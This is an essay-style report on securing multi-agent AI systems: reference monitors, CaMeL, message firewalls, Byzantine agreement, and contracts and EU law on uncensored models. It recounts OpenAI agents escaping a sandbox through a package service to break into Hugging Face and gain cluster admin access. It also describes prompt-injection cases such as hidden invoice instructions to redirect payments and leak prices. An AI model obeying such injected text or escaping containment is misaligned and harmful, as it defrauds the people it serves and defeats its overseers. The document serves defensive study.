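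*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, proposes treating the model inside an agent the way an operating system treats a program it does not trust, letting it run but checking what it tries to do. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, compares every action the model requests with a written policy and blocks those the policy forbids. The policy should give an agent only the permissions its task requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege, and should also specify where information may go after the agent has obtained it.

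The argument applies whatever causes a model to misbehave. The monitor blocks a forbidden payment whether somebody tricked the model, the model made a mistake, or it never had safety training. The paper analyses eleven attacks on real products. In all of them, information could flow where it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed.

### A supplier's message to a buyer's agent

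Suppose the retailer's agent pays invoices. The supplier's agent sends an invoice for $8,000 of lamps, with two instructions hidden in the notes. One tells the retailer's agent to pay into a new bank account. The other tells it to email an outside address the prices the retailer pays other suppliers. The supplier may have planned this, or his agent may run a dark model that passed on the instructions from somewhere else.

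With no defence, a single model reads the invoice and can also send email, open the price list and make payments. If it follows the hidden text, it pays the new account and sends the prices to the outside address. Only the model's training might prevent this.

The retailer can split the work between two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. A planner receives only the instruction from the retailer's staff, for example to pay the invoice if it matches the order, and writes the steps as a short program. A reader receives the invoice and returns the order number, the amount and the account number, but has no tools. The hidden request for the price list has no effect, because the program has no step that sends email and the reader cannot add one. However, the reader may return the new account number, and the program would then pay that account.

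CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to this arrangement. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it, and software checks these labels before each use of a tool. If the retailer requires account numbers to come from its own supplier records, the software refuses the payment because the label on the invoice's account number shows that it came from the supplier's message. In a similar example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), injected text changes a recipient's address and the rules stop the data from going there.

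Labels lose precision when a model combines text from several sources. The software cannot tell which source shaped which part of the answer, so it has to give the answer all of their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that eventually every value may carry every label, which would make the labels useless. Suppliers also sometimes change banks, so the retailer needs a way to approve exceptions. A valid signature on the message would not prove that the new account is the supplier's.

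A short list of allowed tools protects the retailer even if hidden text reaches the planner. The invoice agent needs to look up an order and prepare a payment to an account on file. It does not need email or the price list, and without access to them it cannot leak the prices. But the retailer has to know everything each allowed tool can do. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran a simple connection test without asking. Text hidden in a code file could make it use that test to send out passwords inside an address look-up, the same channel that carried the secret out in Haryati and Zychlinski's experiment.

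Finally, the retailer can require a person to approve any payment, because payments are hard to reverse. The approval screen should take the account number directly from the payment request and show it beside the one on file. If the agent wrote a summary instead, the hidden text could influence what the person reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points of any secure system, since they may approve a request they do not understand or write a policy that allows too much. Someone who approves 200 legitimate invoices a week may stop reading them. A limited search found no measurement of how often people catch a bad request from an agent.

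### What the defences stop and what they cost

If a large firm divides the invoice work among several agents, protecting each one separately may not be enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One fetched job applications from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database told the agents to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents handled it as data. The coordinator then put a summary of the applications into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as an order from its user and added the email to its plan.

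This solution splits each request between agents into two parts. The planner reads the first part, the instruction, which must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The second part holds everything else as named values, which keep their labels and which the planner cannot see. In the retailer's case, the coordinator would tell the payments agent to pay the attached invoice, and the invoice's text would stay out of the instruction.

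They tested this on 949 combinations of task and attack for each of five models. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
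| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The result depended heavily on the model when there was no defence, but not when the channels were separate, at least on these attacks. Zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the figures measure only how well the system kept hidden text out of the plan, not how often a false account number would have got through.

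The defence makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the two strongest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that performance remained comparable with CaMeL on an earlier single-agent test, so the loss appears to vary a lot with the task.

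Most of the failures happened because the planner must write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an order number missing can contact the warehouse, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner included that step in the program. Some programs also used the wrong data. When a helper could not find records for the requested dates, it returned records for nearby dates, and the program accepted them.

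GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added restrictions, but Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against concluding that restricting it has drawbacks and no benefit. Their test uses fixed attacks, and in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks found some that worked against every leading model included. A retailer might still reasonably leave such a model unrestricted for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

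### Messages reduced to fields

A fixed plan works better for an invoice than for a negotiation, where the retailer's agent has to respond to offers that nobody could foresee. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes restricting the language that agents use with each other. The agent can still plan freely, but it never sees the other side's original wording.

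A model converts each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as price, delivery date and cancellation terms. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything that isn't allowed. For example, a price has to be a number and a delivery method has to be on a list. Names cannot come from a fixed list, so the program replaces each with a neutral code such as "hotel_1" and restores the name in the reply. The form has no field for a threat, a deadline invented to hurry the buyer, or an instruction to send email.

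A second filter reduces the detail in what the agent can reveal. For example, it replaces a traveller's home address with the nearest city, or a list of medicines with a note that the person has a food allergy. The other side's messages never reach this filter, so they cannot make it release more.

The tests used 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance, with a hostile agent talking to the user's agent. With GPT-5 as the buyer's model, the two filters cut the success rate of attacks meant to make the agent act against its user's wishes from 60% to 3%, and of attacks meant to extract private information from 84% to 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the quality of the finished tasks stayed the same or improved. These tests are closer to the supplier's case than CaMeL's, because the attacker could keep talking and adjust to the agent's answers.

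If hidden text makes the converter write $9,000 instead of $8,000, the program will still accept the figure because it is a valid number. The retailer would have to compare it with its own order to catch the error. An honest message may also lose important information, such as a warning about faulty wiring in the lamps, if nobody created a field for it. Abdelnabi and colleagues have a model draw up the fields from examples of honest conversations, so a field for a rare kind of warning could easily be missing.

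### The objection that capable models escape

Critics object that a capable enough model will find a flaw in whatever confines it. They can point to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet but let them fetch software packages through a shared service. The agents used that service to make other internet requests and to communicate between sandboxes. They broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

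The paper attributes this to OpenAI not fully applying the principles. The package service could make unmonitored requests, let information pass between sandboxes that should have been isolated, and gave the agents more access than they needed to download packages. The paper concludes that the incident shows a need for better containment, not that containment is impossible.

It adds that written rules have advantages over a well-trained model. People can read a rule, explain why it blocked an action, and check the rules and the monitor against a specification instead of relying only on known attacks. If they remove a permission, everything the rules already forbade stays forbidden. Further training gives no such assurance, since fixing one behaviour can disturb another.

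The reply is a convincing explanation of the failure, but it came after the failure had happened. A designer has to find every indirect route before the agent does. By the paper's own account, this is difficult when containment relies on large general-purpose services, and nobody can yet reliably turn an instruction in ordinary language into a correct set of rules. If another model writes the rules, the defence will include any mistakes that model makes.

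The objection is therefore strongest for agents with broad powers, such as those that write and run code. It is weaker for the retailer's invoice agent, which can only look up an order and prepare a payment. The supplier's model may be very capable, but it runs outside the retailer's system and can only send messages to it. To get past the agent's limits, it would have to take control of the agent and then find a flaw in one of those two functions.

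### Byzantine fault tolerance

Restricting an agent's tools does little to prevent a bad group decision, such as the four firms in the claims network agreeing on the wrong cause of damage. Computer scientists have long studied how a group can agree when some members lie. A system has Byzantine fault tolerance if it keeps working even when some members behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things.

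Under the classical assumptions, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. Suppose that a group has n members and messages can arrive late. The group cannot wait for everyone, because the f faulty members may never answer, so it has to decide once it has n − f answers. But the missing members may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers it has are from faulty members. The remaining n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f false ones:

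n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

Tolerating one faulty member therefore requires a group of four, the size of the claims network. With a suitable protocol, the honest firms would all end up with the same record, even if the haulier's agent told the insurer one delivery time and the retailer another.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Several worker agents answer a question separately. Several evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contains invented facts or contradicts itself, and send their scores to each other. Jo and Park assume signed messages and a known limit on delays, so they require only an honest majority instead of more than two-thirds.

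Each answer's final score is the geometric median of its evaluators' scores, the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

z that minimises Σₖ ‖z − Aₖ‖

Here Aₖ is the list of five scores from evaluator k. Like an ordinary median, this point moves less than an average does when a few evaluators give extreme scores. The group chooses the answer with the highest final score.

In one example, Jo and Park took eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. Using the geometric median of the scores, the group still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the bad one with seven, although eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. Based on the honest evaluators' published scores, simple averaging would have chosen the bad answer with six dishonest evaluators, so the geometric median tolerated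 just one more than averaging.

On 100 difficult exam questions, the method got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting systems. This comparison is weak because Jo and Park assumed, without running the voting systems, that each would settle on an answer from a particular place in the ranking. Their dishonest workers were also easy to spot, since they inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Even so, in the example above the honest evaluators ranked one wrong answer higher than two correct ones.

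### Where the analogy fails

The classical result holds only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, but in an open network an attacker can keep adding faulty members. A group with ten honest members can tolerate four faulty ones, because 14 is more than 3 × 4. If the attacker registers a fifth account, which would have been easy on Moltbook, the guarantee no longer holds. The four firms can avoid this by giving each firm one vote, no matter how many agents it runs.

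Honest agents can also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the four agents misjudges 10% of claims and the group can tolerate one wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, two or more agents will be wrong on about 5% of claims. If all four run the same model and always make the same mistakes, they will all give the same wrong answer on 10% of claims. *SoK*, a review of research on multi-agent security by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), warns that shared prompts and sources can have the same effect as a shared model.

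Most importantly, these protocols were designed to make computers agree on a value, such as which of two payments came first, when agreement is all they need. But the cause of damage to a shipment doesn't depend on what the agents agree on, so four agents can follow the protocol perfectly and still settle on the wrong cause. The review cites work in which individually true reports led a group to a false belief. The haulier's agent could mislead the others in the same way by reporting the supplier's two earlier packing failures but not its fifty good deliveries.

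### Which defences have faced a malicious member

The review covers 197 works, of which 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Sixteen of these test a defence, including Xie and colleagues' detector for hidden saboteurs. According to the review's table, all 16 include an attacker who controls a member of the group, but only three also include hostile text or services from outside the group.

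In the most thorough tests of separating reading from acting, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted hostile text in what the agents read, but all the agents belonged to one trusted system. Their guarantee also requires every agent to keep instructions and data apart, which a supplier running a dark model could decline to do. The retailer can still get much of the protection by treating everything from the supplier as data, but nobody has measured how well that works with CaMeL. Abdelnabi and colleagues did test their filters against a hostile agent, and Abedini and colleagues did the same with trust scores.

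The results from different studies are hard to compare. Of the 44 evaluations, 13 calculate an attack success rate themselves, but they do not all count the same thing; one may count messages and another whole tasks. The 3% of attacks that got through the filters and the 0.0% that got through CaMeL's separate channels therefore do not show which defence is better. Almost all the evaluations also fixed the group's membership in advance. Two let agents create new agents, but under a single administrator, so none tests how well a defence works when strangers join and leave.

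*AEP* (2026) proposes a protocol that limits what agents share. It reports that every explicit injection worked when agents shared all their memory and that none worked under the protocol. It also describes a harder test, in which attackers control 10% or 40% of the agents. These agents behave normally until another agent contacts them, then return misleading content that contains no hostile instruction. The test measures how much the group's work suffers and whether honest agents learn to avoid the attackers' agents.

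Stopping an attack does not undo it, according to the review. If the supplier's hidden text reached a shared summary before the retailer added its defences, other agents may still be using that summary. The retailer would have to trace everything derived from it, repair the records and cancel any permissions granted because of it. Labels showing where data came from would make this easier if the retailer had them from the start. Few of the works in the review test recovery directly.

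### What containment cannot stop

The supplier's agent can also cause harm without a hidden instruction. Suppose it reports that the next delivery of lamps will take six weeks, when the warehouse is full of them, and the retailer doubles its order to avoid running out. The delivery time is a valid number in the right field, and the retailer's agent is allowed to place the order. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) accepts that one agent cannot judge whether another is sincere, though a filter can reject messages that break agreed rules. It also proposes formal rules for a conversation, such as who may postpone a decision and how many replies are enough to proceed. These would help against an agent that keeps delaying a claim, but not against one that gives false information promptly.

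The retailer can sometimes check such a statement elsewhere, for example by asking another supplier about delivery times. It can also cap the size of orders its agent may place without approval, so that bad advice costs less. But only the firm with a reason to lie knows many of the facts in a dispute, such as how hard the driver braked.

Containment also does not prevent harm outside the network. The haulier could use batch numbers that his agent properly obtained for an honest claim in a false report to an insurer who has never dealt with the other three firms. No monitor inside the network would detect the fraud. A filter on outgoing details could withhold the batch numbers, but then the haulier could not make an honest claim either.

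## Agreements between organisations about which models agents may run

The retailer can restrict its own agent, but it needs the haulier's agreement to influence which model he runs. A contract can oblige him to run a particular model, let others check that he does, and pay for the damage if he breaks his promise. In an alert about how easily people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, the law firm Akerman asks companies whether their contracts with vendors cover abliterated models in the supply chain.

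### Promises and shared systems

The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, a framework by Reid and colleagues, sets out what an agreement between firms could contain. It divides federated governance into two layers. In the agreement layer, the firms agree on how they will configure their agents, how they will settle disputes and who will pay for harm. The infrastructure layer consists of the technical systems they share, such as message formats, identity checks and logs.

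A firm cannot tell which model a partner's agent runs unless their agreement requires the partner to disclose it. Reid and colleagues make this point because they expect many firms to use the same few commercial models and so make the same mistakes. A disclosure rule would also cover the haulier's uncensored model, but would provide only his own statement about it.

Joint testing depends less on the haulier's honesty. Reid and colleagues propose that the firms test their agents in a shared environment, deliberately compromising one and observing the effects. The claims network could run the haulier's agent on an abliterated model, have it submit a backdated report, and check whether the insurer's agent pays. The result would show how the other firms' agents respond to one running a dark model, whatever the haulier actually runs. If he refused to take part, the others could build a stand-in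 for his agent, though the test would then depend on their guesses about how he had set it up.

A failure that starts at one firm may first cause visible damage at another. The agreement can therefore require every firm to report incidents and include a joint response plan written in advance. Reid and colleagues note that firms rarely publicise their agents' failures because they fear for their reputations. A haulier who installed the wrong model will be more willing to report it if an early report reduces his penalty.

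The firms need compatible records to reconstruct an incident. Each firm signs the log of its own agent's actions, and a shared system reveals any later alteration. The signature commits the firm to one version of events, but it does not prove that the logged action took place.

The firms also have to agree on what their terms mean. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for 18 units of coffee, dated 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. The term "safety-trained model" could cause a similar misunderstanding. The agreement should define such terms, name an arbitrator and state what counts as evidence. Otherwise each firm can insist that its agent acted correctly. A period in which either side can cancel a large payment also helps, because arbitration takes far longer than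 a transfer between agents.

Reid and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. This limit is reasonable for a study of how agents fail together, but it leaves out the hardest version of the dark model problem, in which an operator signs the agreement and then lies about which model the agent runs.

### Three firms and a subcontractor

Suppose the retailer, the insurer and the haulier sign an agreement about damaged furniture, in which each promises that its own agent will run an approved model. The haulier has gone back to using one. In December he has too many claims to handle, so he pays a two-person claims bureau to draft his accident statements. The bureau's agent keeps refusing to summarise reports that describe injuries, so its owner replaces the model with an uncensored one without telling anyone.

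A driver then asks the bureau's agent to record that a crash happened three hours earlier than it did. He had been driving longer than the law allows, and the insurer doesn't cover such accidents. The old model would probably have refused. The new one changes the time, the haulier's agent forwards the statement under the haulier's name, and the insurer pays $30,000.

All three firms kept their promises about their own agents. A hardware report from the haulier's server would have confirmed that it was running the approved model. The bureau made no promise to the insurer.

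The following clauses illustrate what the three firms could have agreed. They don't come from a real contract, and a lawyer would have to adapt them.

1. **Model.** Each firm lists the exact model file, extra weights and standing instructions that its agent uses, and any other model that writes text for it. It promises that nobody has altered a listed model to refuse less, unless the other firms have agreed to this in writing.
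2. **Changes.** A firm tells the others five working days before it changes anything on its list. After an emergency change, its agent may not submit claims or approve payments until the others have replied.
3. **Checks.** An independent examiner may inspect each firm's system without warning four times a year, and after any incident. The examiner tells the other firms only whether the system matches the list.
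4. **Subcontractors.** A firm may pass work to another operator only if that operator accepts the same duties in writing. The firm is responsible for the operator's agent as if it were its own.
5. **Suspension.** A firm that has good reason to suspect an agent may stop dealing with it. People handle the affected claims until the examiner decides, within five working days, whether the agent may return.
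6. **Compensation.** A firm that breaks these rules pays for the resulting losses, up to $250,000. The limit does not apply if the firm deliberately concealed a breach.

The model clause mainly deters careless changes. An operator who has to list an exact file must find out what he is running, and an owner who wants to get past a refusal will know that he needs permission. A firm with a good reason to use an uncensored model can ask for consent instead of hiding its use. But the clause can't detect violations by itself, so a dishonest operator can list one file and run another. It also fails if the approved file has a hidden fault.

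Requiring firms to give notice of model changes discourages hasty replacements and lets the examiner check a new model before it handles money. The requirement fails if a firm keeps quiet or does not know about a change, for example because a commercial provider has updated a model without changing its name. Agents must also learn about the change. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who cuts his agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent had checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An agent that checks the list of approved partners only once could make the same mistake.

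Inspections deter cheating only to the extent that they are likely to catch it. If the bureau ran the uncensored model only in December and the examiner visited on four random days of the year, the chance of at least one December visit would be about 30%. A signed hardware report with each claim would cover the days between visits. Neither check would reveal a second machine that the owner had hidden, so an inspector can more easily show that a forbidden model is present than that none exists.

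In this example, the subcontractor clause matters most. It gives the haulier a reason to examine the bureau before hiring it, because he would have to pay for its mistakes. It also extends the inspections to the bureau's server. But the inspections will miss that server if the haulier never tells the others about the bureau, and each further subcontractor makes concealment easier. If the haulier went bankrupt, the insurer might be unable to claim against the bureau unless the subcontract gave the insurer that right.

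The haulier may worry more about losing business through suspension than about a distant lawsuit. Suspension limits further damage but does not identify the bad agent or recover the $30,000. A rival could also use it to disrupt an honest firm, so the draft requires good reason and a quick decision. Reid and colleagues cite research on shared resources such as fisheries, where successful groups combined monitoring with penalties that rose with repeated offences. The three firms could likewise start with a warning or a lower payment limit when a mistake looks honest.

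The compensation clause changes the incentive in the earlier invented example of a network of 100 firms, where the haulier saved $500 a year with an uncensored model and bore only $40 of the $4,000 in expected losses. If he also has to repay the losses that the others can trace to him, his expected annual cost is

$40 + q × $3,960

where q is the share of those losses that they trace. The cost exceeds his $500 saving once q is above about 12%. The clause can therefore deter him even if most losses remain untraced, provided he can pay and knows about the risk.

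The cause may be difficult to prove, because the haulier could argue that an ordinary model would also have changed the time of the crash, and nobody can test this afterwards. The firms could avoid this dispute by agreeing that each one pays for any false record its agent or subcontractor submits, whichever model wrote it. The promise about the model would still help prevent losses, but the insurer's right to compensation would not depend on it.

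### When a firm intends to cheat

A firm that joins the network to commit fraud may accept every clause, because its owner expects to keep the money and may have put the contract in the name of a company with no assets. Reid and colleagues describe a related strategy in which an agent deals fairly for a while, then cheats when the stakes are highest. A good record on small claims is therefore weak evidence that a large one is honest.

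The firms can ask for a deposit before they accept large claims from a new member. If cheating brings a gain g and the others catch it with probability p, a deposit S makes cheating unprofitable on average when

S > g/p

Someone who hopes to gain $30,000 and has a one in five chance of being caught would have to deposit more than $150,000. This assumes that he keeps the gain even if he is caught. A delay before payment lets the insurer recover some of the money, so a smaller deposit would be enough. But few small hauliers could set aside even a third of that sum, and a network that demanded it would mostly attract large firms.

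### Licences, platform terms and insurance

Some developers use licences to restrict what others may do with their models. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids users from intentionally removing its safety measures. Qwen2.5-32B is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter the model and contains no rule about safeguards. Anyone who distributes an altered copy must mark the changed files, but someone who alters Qwen for their own server does not have to tell anyone.

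Financial Times journalists removed Llama 3.3's restrictions despite Meta's ban. Meta has a legal claim against anyone who breaks the ban, but the insurer does not, because it is not a party to the licence. The three firms can solve this by requiring compliance with each model's licence in their own contract. They would still need the separate promise about refusals, since running an abliterated Qwen may fully comply with its licence.

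The terms of commercial AI services also apply only to those who accept them. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid their customers to bypass their models' safeguards, but an operator who runs downloaded weights on his own server may have no contract with either company.

A platform that sits between agents is better placed because it can make rules for everyone who uses it. Reid and colleagues class customers as part of a federated arrangement if they accept a business's terms of use before connecting their agents to it. They class customers who cannot be relied on to keep those terms as part of an open environment, so accepting the terms does not by itself make an unknown operator safe to deal with.

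Payment companies have begun to identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks in a purchase recognise that an agent made it. This could help trace a disputed payment, but knowing that an agent paid does not reveal which model it ran.

Certificates have a similar limit. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certified firm should have a procedure for approving new models, but the certificate does not prove that employees followed it in any given case. AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for agents, created by a company that also sells insurance for them. Reid and colleagues refer to AIUC-1 in proposing a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

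Insurance could pay the $30,000 even if the bureau could not. An insurer that covers the bureau's agent also has a reason to ask about the agent's model and to charge more for an unsafe one. But the bureau's owner may give a false answer, or change the model after the policy begins, and an insurer that discovers this may refuse to pay. The victims would then have to seek the money from a two-person business, unless the policy protected outsiders even when the policyholder had lied. Such a policy would cost more, because honest customers would be paying for fraud by others.

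### Markets with controlled entry

The three firms can choose whom they sign with, but a large market needs standard conditions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market that admits an agent only after its operator has met such conditions. The paper's main concern is that many specialised agents might together acquire abilities that none has alone. The entry rules would also affect dark models.

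Each agent, including any created by other agents, would have a permanent cryptographic identity linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. Before entry, an agent would have to meet minimum standards, including resistance to hostile input and a reliable way for authorised people to stop it. It would have to pass new tests as the standards improved. An operator would pay a deposit before their agent could accept high-risk work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

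Such a market would make it much harder for the bureau's owner to return under another name, and it would give the insurer a deposit to claim against. The owner could still change the model after passing the entry tests, so the market would also have to check the running model, for example with a hardware report at the start of each job.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that if safety checks make a careful operator's agent slower and more expensive, buyers may choose a cheaper rival whose risks they cannot see. They propose a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for. This works only if the certificate predicts losses well enough to be worth the price, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

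Tomašev and colleagues also propose that insurers refuse cover to agents without adequate controls and that the market admit only insured agents. An operator would then need approval from both an insurer and the market. This could screen out careless operators more cheaply than a government inspection of every agent. It could also shut out small firms whose risks insurers do not understand, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend disclosure rules that take a firm's size into account.

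*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) points out that even a market with its own currency must connect to existing markets to be useful, and a crisis in it can spread through any of those connections. The paper proposes having people approve consequential actions at the boundary, but warns that agents might overwhelm or manipulate those people.

More simply, the bureau could work outside the market and email its statement to the haulier, whose approved agent would submit the text. The entry check would then never examine the bureau's model. The market therefore needs a subcontractor rule like the one in the draft, and members who obey it.

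Whoever runs the checks would have considerable power. A large firm that controlled admission could exclude its competitors, and an attacker who took over the identity system could admit anyone. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture and say that guarding against it requires ways to hold the administrators accountable. They present the whole design as a research proposal, and many of its parts have no working version yet.

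### The EU's rules on modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain who must meet the EU AI Act's duties for such models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission assumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

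If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Abliteration uses far fewer operations than either threshold. If it takes ten minutes, as it did for Llama 3.3, on a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is roughly 55,000 times higher, and the same processor would need more than a year to reach it.

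It is unclear whether abliteration could count as a significant change despite using so little computing power. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold, which would exclude abliteration. But the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission assesses this case by case. Someone could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals increases its systemic risk with almost no computing power, so a test based on computing power misses the danger. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

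Even a modifier who did count as a provider would have to document his changes and any new training data, but not the whole model. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. None of these rules requires a modifier to tell the insurer which model his agent runs.

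Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for changes below the threshold, and that they seem to leave the responsibility with the original provider. This would be odd for abliteration, because Alibaba would be responsible for documenting changes to Qwen that strangers had made on their own computers, which it might never learn about.

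A business that sells an AI system can still have its own duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that makes small changes to a model and markets a system under its own brand is the provider of that system, but not of the model. A firm that rents out an uncensored model to European customers might therefore have some duties under the Act. The haulier and the bureau are in a different position because they use the model in their own work rather than selling it.

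### Liability for a concealed model

Product liability law may cover some model modifiers that the AI Act does not. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. An increase in risk can make a modification substantial, so a court might apply this rule to abliteration even if it used little computing power. But the directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not repay the insurer's $30,000. It also generally does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a business.

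The insurer would therefore rely mainly on contract law and the law of fraud, which differ between countries. English law imposes no general duty to volunteer information before signing an ordinary contract. If nobody asked the haulier about his model and he said nothing misleading, his silence might not be a breach. Under the model clause, however, an incorrect list breaks a promise even if he made an honest mistake, and a deliberate lie may also be fraud. English courts do not let a party use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud, so the $250,000 limit would not cap his liability for fraud.

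The haulier's own insurance is subject to a stricter rule, because a business that buys insurance in England must disclose the facts that would matter to the insurer's decision. If he deliberately hid an uncensored model that mattered to that decision, the insurer could cancel the policy from the start and refuse all claims. The haulier would then have to pay the other firms himself.

The bureau's owner may not have lied to anyone, because nobody asked him about his model. His liability would depend on what he promised the haulier and whether he knew the statement was false. The insurer would claim against the haulier, who would then try to recover the money from the bureau. To do that, the haulier would want to prove which model the bureau's server was running in December, but by then the owner could have deleted the file. Signed records of the model, made with each statement and stored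 by somebody else, would preserve the evidence.
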